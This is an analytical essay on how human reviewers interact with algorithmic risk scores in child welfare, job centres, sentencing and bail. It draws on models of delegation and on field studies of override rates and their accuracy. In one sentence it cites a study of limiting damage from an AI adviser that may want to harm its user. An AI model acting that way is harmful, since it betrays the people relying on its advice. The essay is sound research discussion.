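The blurred algorithm in the fourth row gives a low score to 800 randomly chosen reports that deserved a high one. A low score then implies a 20% probability of harm, and an alarming call raises the worker's estimate to exactly 50%. Xu assumes that an undecided reviewer does what the institution prefers. In general, when full information is not best, the optimal algorithm keeps one kind of score as informative as possible and blurs the other. But the blurred algorithm would be hard to defend in public. Of the 800 families with a falsely low score, 560 have a child suffering harm, and the worker would miss a fifth of those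 560. Workers who found out might stop trusting the scores, which Xu leaves for experiments to test.

The last row, which is an addition to Xu's comparison, suggests a better remedy. If the worker adopted the agency's cut-off, the most accurate algorithm would again be the best one, and she could safely decide every case. This doesn't settle whether she should adopt it. She considers a needless investigation as bad as a missed case of harm, and by that standard the second arrangement in the table is the best, though it is the worst for the agency. The more accurate algorithm did help her, but she was pursuing a different goal from the agency's.

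### What the agency would have to know

Xu's model assumes that each side knows the other's preferences and how informative the reviewer's private signal is. Whether the agency should delegate can depend heavily on this assumption. In the earlier example of a report with a 40% score, suppose the worker's information would move her estimate to 15% or 55%. If her cut-off is 50%, delegation is worth about 1.6 points to the agency, compared with 1 for investigating at once. If her cut-off is 60%, she never investigates and the agency gets nothing, so a ten-percentage-point error about her cut-off can make delegation worse than investigating at once.

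Records of her decisions may not reveal the cut-off, because private information and different priorities can lead to the same choice. Xu cites Ashesh Rambachan's work on this problem and suggests that experiments could help. If the agency assigned reports to workers at random, it could learn that some close far more than others, but not whether they differ in skill or in priorities. A rule designed for the average worker could also be wrong for many workers.

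An institution needs to know less if it can check what a reviewer proposes. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a 2018 result by Jon and Robert Kleinberg, in which a principal who can verify the value of proposals and accepts only those above a threshold gets at least half of what she would get with full information. Later work by Khodabakhsh and colleagues found no such guarantee when the principal must decide beforehand which actions to allow, without seeing their value. A supervisor can listen to a recording of a call, but may not be able to verify an experienced worker's impression that the caller was hiding something.

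Uncertainty about a reviewer's beliefs causes problems even when everyone has the same goals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers an agent who shares the principal's payoffs but whose beliefs she is unsure of. She should be willing to delegate every possible decision to him only if she totally trusts him, meaning that whenever she learns he expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, she expects the same. Few managers trust every employee that much on every subject, so it makes more sense to delegate particular kinds of decision. *Friend or Foe* (2025) drops the assumption that preferences are known and examines how to limit the damage from an AI adviser that may want to help or to harm, although a caseworker with a different cut-off is a much milder problem.

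The reviewer in Xu's model also updates her estimate exactly as probability theory requires. Real caseworkers may not. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found that the workers it studied disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. Xu expects such departures to make matters worse, but they can also help. In the table above, a worker who ignored every score would raise the agency's result from 7,480 points to 10,120.

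Xu suggests that misaligned preferences could explain why people and algorithms together often perform worse than researchers hoped. The paper contains no data to test this, and reviewers who misread or ignore the algorithm's scores could produce the same results.

### Authority as a reason to look into a case

In Xu's model, the worker has her private information whether or not she gets to decide. Real reviewers have to ask questions and read files to get it, and they may not bother if someone else will decide. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) study this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model. An algorithm replaces the boss and learns what the options are worth with probability *E*. The person learns this with probability *e*, which rises with her effort. If both succeed, whoever has authority picks the option.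 If only one does, the institution uses that one's choice.

With α again standing for the share of the best possible value that the institution gets from the person's favourite option, its expected share is

- *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α if the algorithm has authority
- *e*α + (1 − *e*)*E* if the person has authority.

The value of *e* differs between the two lines. When the algorithm has authority, the reviewer's work matters only if the algorithm has nothing to recommend, so she does less of it. Athey and colleagues compare this to falling asleep at the wheel.

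Suppose the algorithm succeeds 40% of the time, α is 0.8, and the institution's favourite option gives the reviewer only 20% of what she would get from her own. Under the simple effort cost the paper uses as an illustration, she succeeds 60% of the time when the algorithm has final authority, and the institution gets about 69% of the best possible value. When she has final authority, she succeeds 92% of the time and the institution gets about 77%. The institution does better by leaving the decision to her, even though her priorities differ from its own, because she learns more when the decision is hers.

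Without an algorithm, the institution would get 80%. An algorithm with authority would have to succeed more than 75% of the time to improve on that. The exact figures deserve little weight because, under this assumption about how burdensome effort is, a person working without an algorithm always finds the answer, which no real caseworker does. But it is plausible that a better algorithm can reduce the person's effort enough to leave the institution worse off, so the institution may prefer to deploy a weaker one. If the algorithm's success rate is at least α, though, the institution should give it authority no matter how hard the person would otherwise work.

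Athey and colleagues also find that an institution may want what they call an antagonistic AI, whose choices the person especially dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them. A firm might accept that for its own projects. In child protection, families would be harmed whenever the worker failed to find a better option, and the model does not include harm to anyone outside the organisation. It also leaves out professional pride and fear of blame, which could keep a worker asking questions after she has lost the final say.

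Workers' effort complicates the invented agency's choice to keep decisions on cases scored between 63% and 80% for itself. That range depends on how much its workers know today. If they stop enquiring carefully about families whose cases they no longer decide, the agency also loses facts it could have used to find the algorithm's errors.

### Allegheny County's thresholds

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a rule that divides cases by score. Since August 2016, staff on its child welfare hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate a report ("screen it in") or screen it out. The tool uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20. The score reflects the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The county has changed its score thresholds over time.

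| Period | Default is to investigate | Default is not to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2016–2018 | Scores of 18 or more | None |
| Second version, as of April 2019 | Scores of 18–20, with a child under 16 | Scores of 1–10, with every child at least 12 |
| As of April 2024 | Scores of 18–20, with a child under 16 | Scores of 1–12, with every child at least 7 |

The county's own documents contradict Xu, who uses the county as an example and describes reports above the threshold as automatically screened in. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the software replaces some scores with a "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" label and preselects the matching decision, but intake supervisors may override either default and regularly do so. For all other scores, staff see the number and there is no default. The department's current web page, *Allegheny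 Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as a support for professional judgment, though it gives no thresholds.

The county made this mistake easy by first calling the high-risk default a "mandatory screen-in". Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) called it an "auto screen-in" and explained in a note that it did not require an investigation. Staff followed the default in only 61% of cases under the first version. The department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes the defaults as "nudges" and says that supervisors had to give written reasons for not investigating a high-risk report. State law does require the county to investigate any allegation that meets the legal criteria for child abuse, whatever the algorithm's score.

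Like Xu's, the rule leaves the middle of the range to people. But in the model, an institution with a lower cut-off than its workers gains nothing from a default against investigating low scores, because those workers would close the cases anyway. The county had a different problem, because before it introduced the tool, its staff investigated 48% of the lowest-risk reports and closed about one in four of the highest-risk ones. Workers who were only more reluctant than the county to investigate might have closed too many high-risk reports, but they would not have investigated so many low-risk ones. Either private information or inconsistent judgment could explain both patterns. Only 1% of the low-risk reports that staff investigated led to a child's placement in care within two years, which suggests that staff had not often spotted a serious danger missing from the records.

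A threshold also has no effect if staff decide before they see the score. In late 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a short-staffed hotline began sorting calls by how serious they seemed. Staff set some aside as not serious, then found, sometimes a week or two later, that they had high-risk scores. The formal rule had not changed, but staff had handled those families' calls based on first impressions instead. The county gave the hotline extra support and began to monitor how long reports waited.

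The same document describes a reason for overrides that Xu's model cannot represent. Many of the high-risk reports that supervisors closed concerned older children, and staff did not think the allegations sounded like abuse or neglect. The tool had scored these children high because of their long history with public services, and hospital data confirmed that they were at higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. A supervisor could accept that estimate and still think a child abuse investigation was the wrong response. In the model, both sides care about the same fact and choose between the same two actions. The county wondered whether it could direct these teenagers to other services instead of either investigating or closing the case.

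## How often reviewers override the algorithm, and how well

Allegheny's hotline staff declined to investigate about four in ten of the reports that the first version of the tool marked for investigation. This rate alone is not enough to tell whether staff were showing healthy independence or stubbornness. Reviewers may reject a recommendation because they know something the algorithm doesn't, because they would set a different cut-off, or because the last case upset them, and they may accept one because they checked it and agree or because they have no time to check.

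Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal courts. They distinguish two things a judge may add to the recorded facts, either of which can lead to an override: information the algorithm lacks, such as a defendant's remorse, and noise, such as the effect of tiredness. According to their review, judges often override the scores, but there is little evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions.

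### Few overrides in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the process in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The software took eight facts, such as age and education, from the job centre's database. A counsellor interviewed the person and entered answers to 16 more questions, and a formula then assigned the profile. Roughly one in three people were placed in the third profile and could get almost none of the usual help.

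Counsellors had the right to change the profile. Ministry figures from 2015 show that they changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. They had to type in a justification for each change, and a highlighted message warned that the system registered every change. Counsellors also had little time to reconsider a profile. In 2014 each was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the early override rate at just under 1 in 100 and reports that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

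Staff rarely overrode the profiles, even though many job centres were dissatisfied with them. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. They had good reason to complain, since Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. Its data on unemployed people were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance.

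Counsellors still had influence despite the low override rate, because they used much of their discretion before the software produced a profile. The ministry advised them not to show interviewees the list of permitted answers, so they had to fit what each person said to the list. One question asked what made it hard to find work, and the 22 possible answers did not include homelessness. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" if she thought the real problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Some counsellors explained the questions at length, while others skipped those they thought they could answer themselves.

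*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that staff who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to correct it openly and worked around it instead. Changing an answer may have the same effect on the unemployed person's life as changing the profile, but only the profile change appears in the override statistics. The unemployed person could not see which answer the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against the profile, so a harsh or careless answer was harder to detect than an open override would have been.

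### Pennsylvania judges who did not look

In July 2020, Pennsylvania's courts began using a tool that estimates someone's risk of being convicted again within three years of release from prison. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did. The commission's analysis also found no effect.

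After more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile and many about racial bias, the commission removed the tool's most controversial features one by one. In the final version, judges saw a small box on a form, not a risk score. The box showed "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk was low or high, and "NA" if it was in between. "Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report, which describes the defendant's background and can take 60 days or longer to prepare. The commission hoped the reports would help judges find people suited to alternatives to prison.

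But the judges already had habits that none was looking to change. Some ordered a report in every trial case, some only in serious cases, and some hardly ever. Nearly half said the reports were of little use, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. Several did not know where the recommendation was on the form, and one telephoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the tool existed. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's training campaign, which explains part of this, but even enthusiasts for risk assessment thought this tool was poor.

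Pruss found that a small majority of the judges she interviewed supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, and that many wanted more data when passing sentence. Ignoring an algorithm therefore need not mean distrusting algorithms in general. Judges did worry about bias and about treating people as numbers, but these concerns were usually secondary. The sample was small, and only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to talk. Those who did were probably more interested in risk assessment than their colleagues, so the rest may have used the tool even less.

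An override rate would be especially misleading here. A judge who orders a report in every case has an override rate of zero on suggestions to order one, and a judge who never orders reports overrides every such suggestion, even if neither has ever looked at the box. To measure reviewers' independence, an institution would have to know what they would have decided without the recommendation. It could find out by recording their decisions before they see the recommendation, or by withholding it in randomly chosen cases.

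### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Even if an institution knows why its reviewers overrode the algorithm, it needs outcomes to tell whether they were right. In bail decisions, some of those outcomes are missing, because when a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 128 of them (16%) miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would also have released 800 people, including 720 of those the judge released. Of those 720, 100 miss court or are arrested again. The judge detained the other 80, so the algorithm's rate could have been anywhere from 12.5% (100 of 800), if none of the 80 had missed court or been arrested again, to 22.5% (180 of 800), if all of them had. The judge's 16% falls within that range, so no one can tell from the court's records whether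 she did better or worse than the algorithm.

The 80 may not have behaved like released defendants with similar scores, because the judge may have detained them based on information the algorithm didn't have. The comparison is supposed to measure the judge's skill at using such information, so it can't assume the two groups are alike. Other institutions have a similar problem. The invented employment office can find out whether the clerk found work after his adviser removed him from the course, but not what would have happened if he had taken it.

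### Bail judges compared with the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around the missing outcomes in a study of 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as age and previous convictions, and gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins.

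Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. Because release recommendations were far more common, the two kinds of override nearly cancelled out. In 1,000 cases, judges detained about 100 people whom the algorithm would have released and released about 85 whom it would have detained. They released 83% of defendants overall, compared with the 84.5% the algorithm would have released, so an official who looked only at the size of the jail population would hardly have noticed the overrides.

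The researchers wanted to separate disagreement about how many people to release from disagreement about which people to release. For each judge, they calculated

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

where *M* is the misconduct rate, meaning the share of released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest. If a judge releases 75% of defendants, the comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 75% with the lowest scores. A strict judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does has a Δ of zero, however many release recommendations she overrides. A positive Δ means that she chose worse than the algorithm would have done. This removes the kind of disagreement about cut-offs that Xu's model describes and leaves the quality of the judge's predictions.

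To estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate, Angelova and colleagues needed to know what would have happened if judges had released everyone below a given score. No single judge's records could show that, but the researchers could estimate it by comparing judges. Within a given shift and period, the court's rota assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so the judges faced similar groups of people. Some released nearly everyone below the given score, while others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate in that group against the misconduct rate among those the judge released, drew the best-fitting line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm would have released and 14.7% for all defendants together. They repeated this at other scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct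 rate at every judge's release rate.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. When the researchers instead used only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

On average, people released by judges had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm would have produced at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version they published in 2025. They estimate that automating the decisions while releasing the same number of people would have prevented about 300 cases of misconduct a year.

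About 69% of judges also did worse than they would have done by choosing whom to release at random. This figure is much less certain, because its standard error is 14 points and the true share could plausibly be anything from about 40% to nearly all judges. But it is consistent with the estimate that releasing everybody would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people judges did release. The people judges jailed would therefore, if anything, have been slightly less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. Releasing everybody would still have raised the number of people committing misconduct from about 13 to 15 in every 100 defendants.

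A focus on preventing violence did not explain the judges' results, though it could make them look unskilled on a measure that counts a missed court date as heavily as an assault. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crime, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. Concern for racial equality did not explain the results either. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk of misconduct, and these tended to be the more accurate judges. When the researchers replaced the city's simple points system with a more sophisticated algorithm, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

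### What the better judges did differently

How often judges overrode the algorithm did not predict how well they performed. Neither did their years of experience, political party, gender, race or law degree. Only their previous career predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

The two groups even overrode the algorithm in similar cases. To find out where they differed, Angelova and colleagues trained a model for each group to predict its release decisions from the same facts the algorithm used. The models captured the judges' habits, such as being stricter with people on probation. Both models did slightly worse than the original algorithm, by about the same amount. The stronger judges did better than the model of their habits, so they seem to have gained something from their private information. The weaker judges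 did worse than theirs and would have done better to stick to their usual practice.

In this court, private information mostly meant the parts of a printed report that the algorithm did not use. Weaker judges were more reluctant than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helps much to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged by a court officer as a specific danger, although both predict misconduct. They also relied more on money bail, which requires defendants to pay a deposit to go free, and less often ordered supervision, addiction treatment or no contact with a victim.

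Shocking cases strongly affected the weaker judges. Sometimes a judge handled the case of a defendant arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while free before trial on an earlier charge. The judge learned almost nothing about the next defendant from such a case, and another judge had usually made the earlier decision to release. Yet over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct did not measurably decline. The judges returned to their usual release rates by the fourth shift, which is evidence against the idea that they had learned something about risk.

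Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about how they set money bail. The stronger ones said they gave less weight than the others to characteristics such as race, and more to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford. The sample is small, and people don't always know how they decide. The grouping is also rough, because the estimates for individual judges were too uncertain to identify the best 10%. The stronger group therefore included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

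A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would also have trouble identifying them. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. But a court would need hundreds of cases per judge, assigned more or less at random, to learn this, and most institutions that employ reviewers lack comparable data.

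### How far the bail results apply elsewhere

The bail judges had little chance to learn anything that was not in the algorithm's data. They usually decided from the printed report before the hearing, which took place by video, lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. An adviser who spends half an hour with a job seeker has a much better chance of learning that the person has been promised a job in March. The study is therefore strong evidence against overrides based on a quick look at the file, but weaker evidence against those that follow a proper conversation.

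Money bail also makes judges' skill harder to measure. Angelova and colleagues counted a defendant as released if he paid and as detained if he did not. A judge who set bail at $5,000 may have expected the defendant to go home, but whether he did could depend on his relatives' savings. Some of the judges' mistakes were therefore about what defendants could pay rather than how they were likely to behave, though it is fair to hold judges responsible for setting bail without knowing what people can pay.

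Bail suited the study because the law gave judges a single aim that the researchers could measure. Judges were to release most people while keeping misconduct low, and could not detain anyone as a punishment. Many other reviewers have several legitimate aims. A sentencing judge may consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. An Allegheny supervisor may agree that a teenager is in danger but think a child abuse investigation won't help. Measuring these reviewers by one outcome would count some of their good decisions as mistakes.

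Evidence from hiring and medicine points mostly in the same direction. Angelova and colleagues report that a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees. In that setting, unlike the bail court, a high override rate was a warning sign. A study of patients with an irregular heartbeat found no measurable justification for most of doctors' departures from treatment guidelines. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medicines, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

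### Allegheny's wrong scores

Reviewers look much better in a study of Allegheny County, where a software fault created an unplanned test. For some time after the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. This made some families' scores too low or too high, although most were right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores hotline workers had seen and what the workers had done up to the end of 2017.

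The workers took the tool into account. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score called for investigation by default, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. When the tool displayed a wrong score, though, they often acted as if they knew it was wrong.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
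| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All reports displayed as "mandatory screen-in" | 66% |
| Reports displayed as "mandatory screen-in" by mistake | 57% |

If workers had followed the display, the first two rows would be the same. Reports that should have carried the "mandatory" label were about as likely to lead to an investigation when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Below the very top of the scale, an inflated score had little effect on their decisions, and they still investigated more than half of the families the tool had labelled by mistake.

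De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call, and they could look up a family's history in the county's data system, which still had the correct values for facts that the tool had processed as zeros. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, a habit that someone who joined the hotline later might never have acquired. The display showed only a number, not the facts behind it. A list of those facts might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led workers to think they didn't need to open the records.

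The bail judges had to predict people's behaviour better than a working algorithm, while Allegheny's workers had to notice when an algorithm had its facts wrong. The workers' success was measured against the score the same algorithm would have given with correct data. The two results are compatible because a person can be good at spotting that a family's history is missing and still be a poor judge of what that history implies. Together, they suggest that reviewers are more useful for catching faulty inputs than for improving on predictions made from good ones.

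Some evidence suggests that the workers' corrections helped. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. But a social worker decides who gets services, so this shows only that two county employees tended to agree about a family, not what happened to the children. The figures also cover only families that the county investigated, so the missing-outcome problem remains for the rest.

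### Overrides and racial disparities

Reviewers can also change how an algorithm's errors fall on different groups. According to Pruss, Cheng and colleagues found that hotline workers using a child-neglect algorithm in Pennsylvania made the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children smaller than it would have been under the algorithm alone. The workers did this by looking at each family's whole situation and allowing for factors the algorithm could not consider.

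De-Arteaga and colleagues found little change in racial disparities after Allegheny introduced its tool. The share of Black children the county investigated fell slightly and the share of white children rose slightly. This is consistent with the result of Cheng and colleagues, who compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers' decisions before and after they had a tool. If workers offset most of the disparity that an algorithm would have produced alone, a before-and-after comparison would show little change.

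Neither study shows that the individual decisions were better. The gap between two groups' investigation rates can narrow because workers stop investigating Black families who don't need it, or because they fail to investigate when Black children do need it. To distinguish these cases, the county would again need to know what would have happened to the families it did not investigate.

Overrides can also widen disparities, as they did in Kentucky's bail courts. In Virginia, Pruss notes, judges with a sentencing tool punished Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. But when the same judges departed from the tool, they also spared young defendants some of the longer sentences it would have led to, because it treated youth as a sign of risk. An average over all their overrides would hide both the harm to Black defendants and the benefit to young ones.

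### Why equally good reviewers may override at different times

Reviewers who can make only a limited number of overrides have to consider later cases too, and this affects their override rates for reasons unrelated to skill. In Pokharel and colleagues' two-day case, the caseworker's threshold for overriding was half the average gain, because a gain was available on only half of all days. If gains average 10, the threshold is 5.

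For longer periods, Pokharel and colleagues write the threshold as

*V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1)

where τ is the number of periods left, *k* is the number of overrides left, and *V* is the total welfare she can expect from then on if she uses them well. The difference is what one extra override would be worth tomorrow. In the simplest case, where every gain is exactly 10 and she has one override left, the threshold is 5 with two days to go and 7.5 with three, because an extra day gives her another chance to use it. If she has more overrides in hand, each is less precious and the threshold falls.

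The average gain determines the threshold in the two-day case, but how often a case reaches that threshold depends on the spread of gains. The invented offices below have the same average gain.

| | Steady gains | Rare large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a gain, when there is one | Always 10 | 2 nine times in ten, 82 one time in ten |
| Average gain | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold on the first day | 5 | 5 |
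| Chance of an override on the first day | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of an override on the second day | 25% | 47.5% |

In the first office, waiting can't bring anything better, so the caseworker overrides as soon as there is any gain. In the second, the caseworker there passes up small gains in the hope of a large one, then accepts any gain on the last day. A manager who compared the offices on the first day would find one caseworker ten times as likely to override as the other, even though both are making the right choices.

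The model's simulations show the same pattern with more realistic distributions. If a caseworker keeps her override on the first day with probability ψ, she uses it on the second with probability ψ/2, because half of all days offer no gain. She is equally likely to use it on either day when ψ is two-thirds. When households' possible improvements were nearly identical, ψ was about 0.655, so she was slightly more likely to use it on the first day. With the most extreme distribution, in which a few improvements were far larger than the rest, ψ was 0.994, so she almost always kept her override on the first day.

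If the model is right, staff should hold back from overriding in a child protection office or an intensive care unit, where one override in a hundred might save a life. The model assumes that caseworkers know how gains are distributed and how large each gain would be before they decide. But the bail judges showed that reviewers can be wrong about whether there is a gain at all.

The St. Louis housing records are only a loose check on this. Caseworkers' odds of departing from their usual rule were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24% lower at weekends. They departed from it less in November and December than in October, when the federal budget year begins. The model predicts this kind of early use when gains are fairly similar. But Pokharel and colleagues point out that staffing could produce the same pattern. If difficult households wait over the weekend for a decision,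 Monday's cases will include more that don't fit the usual rule, even if caseworkers aren't rationing their departures from it.

The larger problem is that these caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so an "override" here means a departure from the rule that the researchers inferred from the caseworkers' own placements, using a decision tree. Suppose caseworkers routinely sent people leaving hospital to transitional housing, but the tree, which was limited to four questions about each household, left out that rule. Every such placement would then count as an override, even though the staff considered it ordinary. The main estimates changed little when the researchers used trees with two to six levels, so this error is less likely to have produced the results. But the records don't include what each household gained from its placement, so the researchers couldn't tell whether caseworkers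 reserved departures from the rule for the households that would benefit most.

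## How institutions influence reviewers who have the last word

An institution can discourage overrides while leaving the final decision with its reviewers. The Polish job centres did this by requiring typed justifications and showing on-screen warnings. An institution can also add a recommendation to a score that reviewers already see, remove one of the recommendations the software can make, or judge staff by how closely they follow its advice.

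### A penalty for mistakes made against advice

Advice can help a reviewer estimate a risk more accurately. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a second effect, in which a reviewer who goes against a recommendation and turns out to be wrong suffers more than she would have for the same mistake without the recommendation.

Suppose a judge thinks that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime with probability *p* if she releases him. A needless detention causes a loss of *n* and a harmful release causes a loss of *h*. Detaining him has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*n* and releasing him has an expected loss of *ph*, so she should release him if *p* is at most *n*/(*n* + *h*). If a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold is 25%.

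If the algorithm recommends detention, a harmful release may bring her an extra penalty Δ*h*, perhaps in bad publicity. This raises the expected loss from release to *p*(*h* + Δ*h*) and lowers her threshold. If the algorithm recommends release, she may face an extra penalty Δ*n* for a needless detention, which raises her threshold. The right-hand column uses *n* = 1, *h* = 3, Δ*h* = 4 and Δ*n* = 1.

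| Recommendation | Judge releases if the risk is at most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | *n*/(*n* + *h*) | 25% |
| Detain | *n*/(*n* + *h* + Δ*h*) | 12.5% |
| Release | (*n* + Δ*n*)/(*n* + *h* + Δ*n*) | 40% |

The judge follows the algorithm's recommendation whenever she estimates a defendant's risk at between 12.5% and 40%. On its advice, she would detain someone with a 20% risk whom she would otherwise release, and release someone with a 30% risk whom she would otherwise detain. Her estimates already include anything she learned from the recommendation, so the penalties alone explain the difference.

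The institution doesn't incur these penalties, but it does incur the losses from worse decisions. By its own standard, detaining the defendant with a 20% risk has an expected loss of 0.8, and releasing him has an expected loss of 0.6. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties never reduce the institution's expected losses if it and the reviewer otherwise agree about how bad each mistake is. In some situations, every possible rule for making recommendations does worse than giving the reviewer no advice.

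The penalties have no effect on a judge who is certain, because she doesn't expect to be wrong. They matter most when her private information points one way but doesn't settle the question. For example, an adviser who has seen a letter offering the clerk a job in March can safely remove him from the training course, but one who has only a strong impression that his old employer will take him back may keep him on it rather than risk a penalty.

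### Where the penalty comes from

McLaughlin and Spiess give two explanations for the penalty, the first of which is institutional. A bad outcome may trigger an audit or a complaint, and a person who followed the recommendation can more easily explain what happened. For example, a manager who hires someone who performs badly is in less trouble if every assessment favoured that candidate.

This protection is usually lopsided. If a judge releases someone against advice and he commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if she jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody finds out. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued for it. Δ*h* will therefore tend to be larger than Δ*n*, and recommendations to be cautious will be harder to resist than recommendations to take a risk.

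The second explanation is psychological. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and a reviewer may treat the recommended action as her starting point for counting losses. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, the extra penalties are (λ − 1)*h* and (λ − 1)*n*. With λ at 2, the judge's threshold would be about 14% after advice to detain and 40% after advice to release, even if no one checked her decisions.

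An institution can also make every override more burdensome, mistaken or not, by requiring a form or a supervisor's signature. If each release against advice places a burden of *d* on the judge, her threshold becomes (*n* − *d*)/(*n* + *h*). A burden of 0.5, half as bad as a needless detention, lowers it from 25% to 12.5%, the same as a penalty of 4 for a release that goes wrong. Modest paperwork can therefore have as much effect as a severe but rare punishment. Unlike a penalty for mistakes, paperwork can also lead a reviewer to follow a recommendation she knows is wrong. At *d* = 1, the judge would have no reason to release even a defendant she was sure was harmless.

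### When the institution wants the pressure

So far, the institution and the reviewer have agreed about how bad each mistake is. If they disagree, pressure to follow recommendations can serve the institution's goals, as McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge.

In the earlier child protection example, the agency's cut-off for investigating was 30%, while its worker's was 50% because she considered a needless investigation as bad as a missed case. Suppose she faced an added penalty for missing a case she had closed against advice, and that penalty was 4/3 as bad for her as a needless investigation. For reports the agency recommended investigating, her cut-off would then fall to 1/(1 + 1 + 4/3), or 30%, the same as the agency's.

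The agency would have changed the reviewer's decisions without persuading her of anything, but it would have to set the penalty at the right size. If the extra penalty were three times the ordinary cost, her cut-off would drop to 20% and she would investigate families that the agency would leave alone. An agency can't easily set the penalty precisely, because much of it depends on newspapers, courts and her own conscience.

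### Giving no recommendation

An institution that shares its reviewers' priorities has a reason to withhold some of its advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest limiting how often the algorithm gives the recommendation that distorts reviewers' decisions more. For example, if judges are too afraid to reject advice to detain, the algorithm should recommend detention in fewer cases than it would if it made the decisions itself.

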